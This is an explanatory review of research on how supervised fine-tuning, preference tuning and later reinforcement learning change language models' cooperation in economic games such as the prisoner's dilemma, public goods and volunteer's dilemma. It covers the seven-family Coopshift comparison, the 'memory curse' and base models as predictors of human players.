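# How fine-tuning changes the way language models cooperate, compete and negotiate, and how far the changes can be predicted

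## The games, the training stages and what would count as a change in disposition

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies now run such models as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the program around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its records and calls other software. Some agents deal with parties whose interests differ from their user's, such as a seller, a rival bidder or another program drawing on the same budget. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, can change how a model behaves towards these parties.

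Researchers measure the change with small games from economics, because the payoffs are exact and every choice is easy to score. They hope to find a strategic disposition, which is a stable tendency to cooperate, retaliate or bluff across different prompts and partners. Being able to predict a change in disposition from tests made before fine-tuning would be useful, because the people who vet a model are often not the people who later adapt it.

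### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs they earn the following points, Row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for Column, so two players who look after their own points both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, the dilemma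 depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. The order is T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Games with this conflict between individual and group interests are called social dilemmas.

Repetition with the same partner weakens the case for defecting, because a defection today can cost cooperation tomorrow. How much it weakens depends on the odds that there is a tomorrow. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that another round follows. Let the partner play grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now collects 5, then 1 in each later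 round, for 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

Self-interested players can sustain cooperation once δ reaches the threshold, but they may still not cooperate, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments on 2,415 human subjects and found that people cooperate more when another round is more likely, but mainly after practice. For one set of payoffs, their fitted model puts opening-round cooperation in a person's first repeated game at 49% when δ is about 0.1 and 62% when it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth game, the figures are 20% and 81%.

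Players who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in any round. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players defect then. Since cooperating in round nine can't change that, they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Shared pools and prices

The public goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. Each of n players holds one unit and either keeps it or pays it into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who paid in nothing. A contributed unit therefore brings its giver back only r/n. With five players and r = 2 that is 0.4, and one player's payoffs look like this:

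| | The four others contribute | The four others keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| **Keep** | 2.6 | 1.0 |

A player earns 0.6 more by keeping the unit, whatever the others do, yet all five end up with twice as much if everyone contributes as they do if everyone keeps. The four payoffs are in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. For both games, researchers usually report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates.

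Measuring price bargaining takes more than a rate of that kind. Suppose a buyer would pay at most 100 for an item and the seller would accept no less than 60. These are their reservation prices, which each side normally keeps to itself, and the gap of 40 is the surplus. A price of 70 gives the buyer 30 of the surplus and the seller 10. If the talks fail, both get nothing, so they disagree over the price but both want a deal. A buyer that never goes above 65 will keep at least 35 of the 40 whenever it trades, but it will fail to reach a deal with any seller who holds out for more. Anyone who trains buyers and sellers to win better prices therefore has to count failed deals as well as prices.

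### What early tests of finished models found

The first experiments used models as their makers sold or released them. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. The first version of the paper, from 2023, covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these results are about models now several generations old. In one test, GPT-4 played a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in every later round.

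This looks like grim trigger, and the paper calls it unforgiving. But defection also scores higher against a partner who now always cooperates, earning 10 points a round compared with 8 for cooperation. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which by the payoff table is worth 95 points, compared with 72 for steady cooperation. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started to cooperate again. However, GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue, which fits a fixed habit better than a calculation about the future.

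*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had three models play longer games, of 100 rounds, against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. The models were Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, in their 70-billion-parameter chat versions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but its cooperation rose steeply against more cooperative opponents, with the turning point between 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with hostile opponents and never reached full cooperation with friendly ones. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds against every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly 100% against one that never did.

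Defecting in every round earned the most points, because these opponents ignored everything the model did. Defection could not reduce their future cooperation, so the argument for cooperating in repeated games did not apply. Llama 3 therefore played most profitably of the three models against mixed opponents, but it gave up points against the one opponent it could have exploited in every round. Fontana and colleagues interpret the pattern as partly a matter of values, with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative than human players typically are.

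Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's neglect of the future may stem from its training on next-word prediction. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the models in the two studies played quite differently, since all of them had that training. Llama 2 and Llama 3 differ in the text they were first trained on, the example answers their developers showed them and the preferences they were tuned to, and the gap between them could have arisen at any of these stages. Tests of finished models show only the combined effect. Separating the effects of each stage requires checkpoints, which are versions of a single model saved at successive points in its training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares such checkpoints across seven model families.

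### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a huge collection of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each token given the ones before. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may well follow a question with more questions.

Everything after that is post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to prompts supplied by developers. Preference optimisation follows, using judgments about which of several responses is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's judgments, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference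 optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a second model.

A further stage of reinforcement learning (RL) makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn a higher reward, based on a checkable result such as a correct sum, a program that runs or points in a game. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for any of these steps by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

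The stages usually come in this order, but they can overlap, since RLHF is itself a kind of reinforcement learning. Van Duijn and colleagues list what each stage contributes as an open question. They report one view that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and that post-training only gives the model a usable way to show it. If that were also true of strategic behaviour, a base model would already have the dispositions of the models fine-tuned from it, and a good enough test could detect them. If examples and rewards instead create new habits, no test of the base model could detect those habits.

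### Two tests under one name

People use "base-model test" for two different procedures. A scientist who asks what post-training does to cooperation tests the purely pretrained model and then its post-trained successors. A company that wants a purchasing agent does something else. It takes a general assistant, which has already been through SFT, preference optimisation and probably RL, and fine-tunes that for the job. Its engineers may well call the assistant their base model, and a safety test of it a base-model test. The accurate name is starting model: the model from which a given fine-tuning run begins. (There is even a looser usage. The "base version" of GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' experiments with human players is the finished product without a special prompt.)

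The use of a result depends on which training stages it compares. Suppose post-training as a whole lowers a model's cooperation rate by 20 points. That doesn't predict how fine-tuning will change the purchasing agent, because the assistant it starts from already reflects the drop, and the later fine-tuning may raise or lower cooperation. For the agent, the useful comparison is between the assistant and the fine-tuned version, ideally in the same harness, because the harness's prompts and records also affect play. Access to the stages also differs, since anyone with a subscription can test a commercial assistant, but outsiders can test the pretrained model only if its developer releases it.

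### Telling a changed disposition from its look-alikes

Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of rounds before fine-tuning and 30% after. Training may have made it more selfish, but the same drop would appear if the model had only learned to follow the rules, answer in the requested form, or choose less randomly.

Fontana and colleagues tested whether each model understood the games by asking it about the payoffs, past moves and running totals during play. They refined the prompt until accuracy on most questions was between 80% and 100%. They also found that Llama 2's behavior depended on how much of the game's history its prompt included. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 soon began to defect, as it should. With the full history in its prompt, it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the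 end. The return to cooperation more likely reflects trouble using a long prompt than a forgiving disposition. If so, fine-tuning that fixed this trouble would have sharply lowered the cooperation rate in the full-history games without changing the model's disposition.

Answer format can distort results just as much. Akata and colleagues dropped six smaller open models from their main experiments because these picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time. Such a model would appear highly cooperative if "cooperate" were listed first. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the order and the labels. When Akata and colleagues did so for GPT-4, mutual cooperation with the partner that defected once stayed at or below 10% in all but two of the variants. Purely pretrained models are the hardest to test because they often have trouble with the question format. Van Duijn and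 colleagues, discussing a different kind of test, note that researchers can get round this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to alternative continuations.

Randomness is the least visible of the three. If a player tosses a coin in a share ε of its decisions and cooperates at its own rate c in the rest, its observed cooperation rate is ε/2 + (1 − ε)c. With c fixed at 20%, the observed rate is 44% when ε is 80% and 23% when ε is 10%. Training that only reduced ε from 80% to 10% would therefore lower the observed rate by 21 points. Any rate near one half is suspect because random play could produce it. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whether the benefit-to-cost ratio was high or low relative to the number of neighbours each player had, as it would if it played at random. Its play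 was not purely random in Fontana's games, where it cooperated more with friendlier opponents. One way to estimate ε is to add a control game in which cooperating also gives the player its highest payoff. A self-interested player that understands the rules would defect there only because of the coin toss, in a share ε/2 of its decisions.

A difference that survives these checks counts as a change in disposition only if it also persists when the story around the game changes. GPT-4's choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma depends in part on that story, according to *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*. When the game was presented as a matter between friends, GPT-4 gave the lack of a later round as a reason to cooperate, since there would be no chance to repair the friendship. In the textbook reasoning, the lack of a later round is a reason to defect.

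The choice of partner affects results in the same way. When copies of one model play each other, fine-tuning changes both players, and a small rise in defection can grow as each copy reacts to the other. Using opponents that follow a fixed script removes that feedback and isolates how the model itself now responds to a given history. The most convincing evidence of a changed disposition would be a difference before and after fine-tuning that holds against scripted opponents and under several stories, and that shifts in a consistent direction as the payoffs and δ change.

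## Seven model families compared before and after post-training

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues compare three checkpoints from each of seven families of openly released models: the base model, the same model after SFT, and a later version tuned on preferences or rewards, which they call "aligned". On average, the post-trained checkpoints cooperate less than the base models in six of seven games, and their cooperation falls more when they can see more of the past. The finding of greater sensitivity to the past holds up fairly well. The lower cooperation is harder to interpret, because several base models seem to have chosen moves with little regard to the game.

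### Twenty-one checkpoints and seven games

The families are OLMo-3, SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath, Zephyr (which starts from Mistral-7B), Tülu 3 (from Llama-3.1-8B) and Nemotron-Cascade (from Qwen3-8B). The models have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so they are small next to the commercial models that companies run as agents. The "aligned" checkpoints were trained with DPO in four families, RLHF in InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, and GRPO in DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model. An average over all seven therefore doesn't measure the effect of any one method.

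One of the seven games is the public goods game. The donation game is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts the round with 2 points and either spends c points to give b points to each of the other two, or gives nothing. In the common-pool game, three players each take a small or large amount from a shared resource, and each unit is worth less the more they take in total. In the volunteer's dilemma, all three players benefit if at least one volunteers, but each volunteer pays a cost. In the trust game, an investor keeps or invests 10 points, and two trustees decide whether to send back part of the proceeds.

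In the assurance game, each player either takes a safe 3 points or joins a project that gives each participant between 3.15 and 4.2 points if enough players join and nothing if too few do. Joining is therefore in the interest of any player who expects the others to join. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a claim. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets a bonus and the other loses the same amount. For example, if claims run from 2 to 9 and the bonus is 1.7, two players who both claim 9 receive 9 each, while a player who claims 8 against 9 receives 9.7 and the other receives 6.3. Claiming one less than the other player earns more than matching their claim, so two players who follow this reasoning to the end both claim 2.

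Each checkpoint faced 84 payoff settings, both as one-off decisions and in 200-round games among copies of itself. The prompts for repeated games put the chance of another round at 99% and told the model to maximise its long-run points. The model saw at most the last 2 rounds or the last 40, wrote a short rationale and then chose an action.

With a 99% chance of another round, self-interested players could sustain cooperation in the donation game at every setting. A lone defector earns T = 2 + 2b, while each player earns R = 2 − c + 2b if all cooperate and P = 2 if all defect. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = c/(2b). In the study, 2b/c is 2.4, 2, 1.4 or 1.1, so the thresholds are 0.42, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.91.

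### Cooperation with forty rounds in view

The table gives the average cooperation rate, in percent, across the seven families with 40 rounds visible. In each pair, the left-hand figure is for the payoff setting most favourable to cooperation and the right-hand one is for the least favourable. For the traveler's dilemma, the table instead gives the average claim on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100.

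| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 59.8 → 57.2 | 43.2 → 33.7 | 42.2 → 31.4 |
| Common pool | 68.0 → 65.6 | 31.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 19.5 |
| Donation | 54.3 → 54.3 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
| Volunteer | 80.6 → 70.2 | 51.9 → 42.3 | 46.0 → 33.8 |
| Assurance | 87.2 → 87.3 | 80.8 → 75.0 | 85.2 → 76.4 |
| Traveler's (claim) | 39.6 → 37.9 | 67.2 → 67.4 | 62.6 → 60.4 |

In the trust game, too, models at both post-trained stages cooperate less than the base models. Across all six two-action games, the SFT average is below the base average at 66 of 68 payoff settings, and the aligned average is below it at 64.

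The gap between base and aligned models is widest in the donation game, where less cooperation means fewer points for the players. When c and b are both 0.6, a group with cooperation rate p earns 2 + 0.6p points per player per round. At that ratio of benefit to cost, base models cooperated 53% of the time on average and aligned models 9%, which would earn them about 2.3 and 2.05 points. In the volunteer's dilemma, a lower rate can instead help the players, because the best outcome has exactly one volunteer. When a volunteer gives up 87.5% of the benefit, each player keeps 12.5% of it if all three volunteer, but they average 71% if only one does.

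Post-trained models also respond more to the payoffs. In a linear fit across the four payoff settings, cooperation in the public goods game falls by 2.9 points for base models, 9.8 for SFT models and 10.5 for aligned models. In the assurance game it falls by 0.0, 7.7 and 12.0 points. These responses are still weak by the standards of game theory. In a single volunteer's dilemma with three self-interested players who each volunteer with probability p, a player is indifferent between volunteering and not when the chance that neither of the others volunteers, (1 − p)², equals the cost divided by the benefit. That gives p = 65% at the lowest cost in the study and 6% at the highest. Over the same range, the aligned models' rate of volunteering fell from 46% to 34%.

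The traveler's dilemma is the exception to the general drop in cooperation. Post-trained models make higher, more cooperative claims there, except in the Nemotron family, where claims fell from about 58 for the base model to about 25 after SFT. This suggests that post-training doesn't simply make models more selfish, since that should have lowered claims in every family.

### What the base models were doing

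Across the four donation settings, the base models' average cooperation rate is 54.3%, 52.9%, 53.7% and 54.3%. Because the rate stays near one half whatever the payoffs, the models may be choosing at random rather than showing a disposition to cooperate. The results for individual families suggest that random choice is not the whole explanation. The next table shows each base model's donation rate at the most favourable payoffs with 40 rounds visible, and its family's rate after SFT.

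| Base model | Public goods | Donation | Volunteer | Assurance | Traveler's claim | Donation after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 30.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5 | 91.4 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 26.6 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 47.1 | 51.4 | 74.5 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| InternLM2 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 35.5 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
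| OLMo-3 | 20.3 | 2.2 | 83.4 | 98.3 | 90.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.8 | 1.0 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 58.5 | 5.5 |

The average of 54% describes none of the seven models well. InternLM2 comes closest to random play, with a rate between 35% and 46% at every payoff setting in all five games where the players have the same two choices. That includes the assurance game, where its SFT successor joins 64% to 71% of the time. Mistral-7B's rate is also near one half in the donation game, but it joins in the assurance game far more often than it contributes in the public goods game, so its choices depend partly on the rules.

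SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1-8B may appear cooperative simply because they tend to pick whichever option comes first. Akata and colleagues dropped six small models from their experiments because of this habit. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much the same team, used the label A0 for cooperation in the two-action games but for the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. *Coopshift* builds on that set-up but doesn't report its own labels. If the labels were the same, a model that always chose A0 would cooperate in nearly 100% of two-action decisions and make claims near 0, which is almost exactly what SmolLM2 did. SFT then raised SmolLM2's claims to 62, as would happen if it had only broken the habit, so the exception in the traveler's dilemma may have the same cause as the drop in cooperation in the other games. DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1-8B fit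 this pattern less well, with claims around 30. Copying could also play a part, since a base model is trained to continue text and a record that repeats one label 40 times makes the same label more likely to come next.

These three families account for about 93% of the 38-point average fall in cooperation in the donation game at the most favourable payoffs. SFT lowers their cooperation rates by 76 to 92 points, while changes in the other four families range from −15.5 to +4.5 points. In the public goods game, also at the most favourable payoffs, SFT raises cooperation in three of those four families, including by 47 points for Nemotron.

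Liu and colleagues answer the worry about base models by noting that two of them, InternLM2 and Qwen3-8B, respond to the game's history. This is weak evidence that InternLM2 understands the game, because its play hardly depends on the payoffs. Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3 provide better evidence. Both gave almost nothing in the donation game and nearly always joined in the assurance game. As the cost of volunteering rose, OLMo-3's rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30%, a slope much closer to that of the self-interested calculation than the average slope at any stage.

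So the base models with the clearest grasp of the games were hardly cooperating in the donation game to begin with, and post-training had little to take away. The evidence doesn't support a general picture in which pretraining gives models a cooperative disposition and post-training removes it. It fits better with post-training teaching several of them to attend to the game at all. (How well a base model predicts the choices of human players is a separate matter, since a poor player can be a good predictor.)

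### The memory curse

Liu and colleagues found in *The Memory Curse* that models often cooperate less in repeated games when they can see more past rounds. They had seven finished models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, play four games for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a pattern they call the memory curse. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with 2 rounds visible and 21% with 80. Some of the 18 declines were much smaller, such as Mistral-7B's from 38% to 35% in the trust game.

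A long prompt might confuse a model, as it probably confused Llama 2 in Fontana and colleagues' games. To test whether this explained the decline in cooperation, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 10% to 84% for Gemma-3-12B, but only from 3% to 36% for GPT-OSS-20B. Length alone therefore can't explain the decline. The content of the record matters, and in ordinary play the record fills up with real defections.

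Models often cooperated less when they reasoned before acting. In the most extreme case, the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its choice but 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect. In the public goods game, it raised Gemma-3-12B's contribution rate from 0% to 53%.

The team also trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on 1,751 rationales from public goods games, selected because they dwelt on future consequences. They call the model without the adapter "base", but it is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a starting model in the sense used here. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in public goods. It also rose in three games that were not in the training data, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

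The researchers see this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. They selected rationales by style rather than by the action taken, but 98% of those that passed the filter ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as much as it learned to think ahead. It probably didn't just copy a label, because the cooperative action was labeled A0 in the training examples but A3 in the traveler's dilemma. It could also have learned to cooperate whatever its partners do. Its partners were copies of itself, and among copies, a model that always cooperates looks the same as one that shrewdly reciprocates.

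### How post-training changes the response to history

*Coopshift* measures the memory curse at each training stage. Let p(L) be the cooperation rate when at most L past rounds are visible. The measure is

H = p(40) − p(2),

so a negative H means that seeing more of the past lowers cooperation. Averaged over the six two-action games, H is −1.2 percentage points for base models, −8.1 after SFT and −10.9 for aligned models. By family, the values are:

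| Family | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |

Cooperation declines in both the SFT and aligned models of every family, and the decline is larger than in the base model for every family except InternLM2. Most of the added decline appears by the SFT stage. The aligned models' H is 9.8 points below the base models', with SFT accounting for 6.9 points and the step from SFT to aligned for another 2.8.

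The seven families are a small sample and vary considerably. Based on that variation, the 95% interval for the change from base to SFT is about −13.7 to −0.2 points, which barely excludes zero. The interval for the change from SFT to aligned is −6.9 to +1.2, so preference and reward tuning may have no consistent effect of their own. The games also differ; in the assurance game, base models lose more cooperation than SFT models as the record grows.

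The doubts about the base models apply here too. A model that gives the same answer whatever the prompt contains must have an H near zero, and SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1-8B do. Their larger declines after SFT may show only that they had started to respond to the record. OLMo-3 and Nemotron-Cascade are better tests because their base models did respond differently to different games, and both families show the amplification. In OLMo-3, SFT turns a slight gain into a loss of 13.5 points, which aligned training then reduces. In Nemotron-Cascade, the loss grows at both steps, and more at the RLHF step than at SFT. Two families are too few to settle the matter, but they make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from base models that ignore the prompt.

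Post-trained models far above 8 billion parameters show the memory curse. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, fell from 93% to 7% in the trust game. But *The Memory Curse* tested no base versions of these larger models, so it is unknown whether post-training amplifies the effect at that scale.

### Single decisions and repeated play

Much of the research on post-training and cooperation relies on single decisions, which are easy to collect but can be misleading about repeated play. In one-shot public goods games, aligned models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than SFT models, but in repeated play with 40 rounds visible, they contributed 0.8 points less often.

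That reversal is an average, and results vary widely between families, with a standard deviation of about 20 points in the repeated-play difference. In the Zephyr family at the most favourable payoffs, preference tuning raised contributions from 57% to 91%, while in DeepSeekMath the GRPO stage cut them from 36% to 4%. The evidence is firmer in the volunteer's dilemma, where the aligned models went from a 2.7-point advantage in single decisions to a 7.3-point deficit in repeated play, and the difference moved in the same direction in all seven families. In the trust game, the difference moved slightly in the opposite direction.

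A single decision leaves out the feedback between copies, which can compound small differences over 200 rounds.

Recent commercial models show an even larger gap between single and repeated games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, instructing each to maximise its own points. In one-shot dilemmas, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the groups' average payoff was 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly and could see only the last three rounds.

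Tewolde and colleagues also tried other ways to make cooperation more rewarding. Binding contracts, which let players promise each other payments for particular actions, scored 0.80, and a mediator that could decide for players who chose to let it scored 0.70. Reputation, where partners changed every round but could see each other's record, scored only 0.32. The score fell to 0.23 when players could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners. More information about the past again went with less cooperation, although here the information was about other players' games.

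### Fixed records, with and without a future

Liu and colleagues ran two further tests to remove the feedback from self-play. In both, they gave different checkpoints the same history and asked each for one decision.

In the final-round test, the model saw either no record of earlier play or a scripted record of 2, 10 or 40 rounds in which, for example, everyone cooperated or only the partners did. In one version of the prompt, the model read that this was the last round. In the other, it read that there was a 99% chance of another round, that its action would be visible in future rounds, and that its goal was long-run points. A self-interested player should cooperate less in the last round.

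In the common-pool game, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint, as the theory suggests, by 6 points for base models, 14 for SFT models and 25 for aligned models. In public goods it made almost no difference on average, with contributions of 73.7% in the last round and 73.2% when more rounds remained. In the traveler's dilemma it lowered claims by 13 points, the opposite of what the theory suggests. GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round of Akata and colleagues' games, and these smaller models showed a similar failure, but only in some games. Post-training strengthened the response to future rounds where a response existed, but it did not produce a general understanding of why future rounds matter.

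The hidden-record test covered only public goods games and the SFT and aligned checkpoints. The researchers took records from real games and either showed them to the model or hid them. When more rounds remained, showing the record lowered contributions from about 58% to 42% for SFT models and from about 63% to 41% for aligned models. In the last round, it lowered them by 16 and 12 percentage points, respectively. The partners could not react, so feedback cannot have caused these drops. The models respond directly to a record of past defection, even in the last round, where the return from contributing is the same whatever happened before.

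The record seems to affect aligned models more than SFT models when there is future play, and less when there is none. But the interval for that shift runs from −24.3 to +2.5 points, so it could be due to chance. A larger problem is that the test didn't include base models, so it can't show whether the added decline in self-play comes from SFT making models react more strongly to a given record or from the worse records that SFT models create for each other.

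### Seven stages of one model

Post-training usually continues past the checkpoint that *Coopshift* labels aligned. NVIDIA put its Nemotron-Cascade model through four more rounds of reinforcement learning and released a checkpoint after each. The rounds rewarded, in order, following explicit instructions, solving mathematics problems, writing programs that pass tests, and repairing software. None of these tasks is obviously related to social dilemmas. The table shows average cooperation in the six two-action games, in percent, and H in points. The payoff settings differ slightly from those of the main comparison.

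| Stage | One-shot | 40 rounds visible | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3-8B) | 57.8 | 54.5 | −6.4 |
| SFT | 39.0 | 45.8 | −10.6 |
| RLHF | 50.6 | 38.7 | −19.9 |
| Instruction following | 66.1 | 55.9 | −11.7 |
| Mathematics | 63.4 | 57.5 | −11.6 |
| Programming | 59.9 | 55.5 | −7.5 |
| Software repair | 60.4 | 54.3 | −10.4 |

SFT and RLHF together lowered cooperation in repeated play by 16 points. The instruction-following stage then raised it by 17 points, and it stayed near the base model's level for the rest of post-training. The finished model cooperated almost as often as the base model (54.3% compared with 54.5%), but a longer record of past play lowered its cooperation by 10.4 points, compared with 6.4 for the base model.

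Later training undid much of the steep decline that appeared at RLHF, and after the programming stage H was within the noise of the base model's value. With the trust game excluded, the programming checkpoint declined slightly less than the base model.

At first, the restored cooperation also depended less on the payoffs. After RLHF, fitted cooperation in the five games other than trust and the traveler's dilemma was on average 12.6 points lower with the least favourable payoffs than with the most favourable. After the instruction-following stage, the model cooperated more, but this gap was only 0.8 points. By the software-repair stage it was back to 12.8 points.

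The RLHF checkpoint shows that testing a model before fine-tuning can fail to predict how it will behave afterwards. Its cooperation rate in long games was 38.7%, and the next round of training, on a task unrelated to games, raised it to 55.9%. The base model's rate would have predicted the finished model's very well, but only because large changes in opposite directions happened to cancel out. These results come from a single training sequence. The repeated runs behind the figures are new games with the same checkpoints, so they don't show whether repeating the training would produce the same changes.

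## Base and post-trained models as predictors of human players

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B predicted people's next moves in two repeated games much better than the post-trained version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although it may have played Liu and colleagues' games mostly by picking the first option. The base model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.41 with people's actual moves, compared with −0.15 for the post-trained model.

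Those two figures come from an experiment, reported in March 2026, that tested 120 pairs of open models on more than 10,000 human decisions. Each pair consists of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models range from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Base models were the better predictors in most of the comparisons on long games, but the worse predictors in most of those on single decisions.

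### From word probabilities to a forecast

The human decisions come from four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which in most versions loses value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for a product that each values differently. In persuasion, a seller recommends a product and the buyer decides whether to buy it. The fourth kind consists of two matrix games, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, which people played for ten rounds each in Akata and colleagues' experiments. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. In the first three kinds of game, people played against language models without being told.

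The researchers wrote out each game up to the point where a person had to decide. They ended the prompt partway through a line of structured data, so that the next word should be the decision. They then used the model's probabilities for the possible decision words to calculate a forecast. For example, if the model gave 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, dividing 0.54 by the 0.90 total for decision words gives a 60% forecast of acceptance. After doing this for every decision, the researchers calculated the correlation between each model's forecasts and people's choices, and counted a win for the model with the higher correlation.

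Correlation is higher when a model gives higher probabilities to the offers that people accepted than to the ones they turned down. It does not depend on whether the probabilities are right on average. If all of a model's forecasts were 20 points too high, its correlation would be the same as without that error.

Two filters removed pairs that could not give a useful comparison. The first excluded a pair from a game if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on recognised decision words. The second excluded a pair from a game if neither model's correlation reached 0.3, because both were then poor predictors. The table lists base-model wins first, with and without the filters.

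| Game | Pairs kept | Wins, filtered | Wins, all 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 79 | 75–4 | 100–20 |
| Persuasion | 36 | 32–4 | 87–33 |
| Negotiation | 26 | 25–1 | 94–26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 94 | 81–13 | 99–21 |
| Total | 235 | 213–22 | 380–100 |

After filtering, base models win almost ten comparisons for every one they lose. But the filters removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons, including 94 of the 120 in negotiation. Without the filters, base models still win more often, but the ratio falls to 3.8 to 1. Counting pairs also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and a few pairs share a model.

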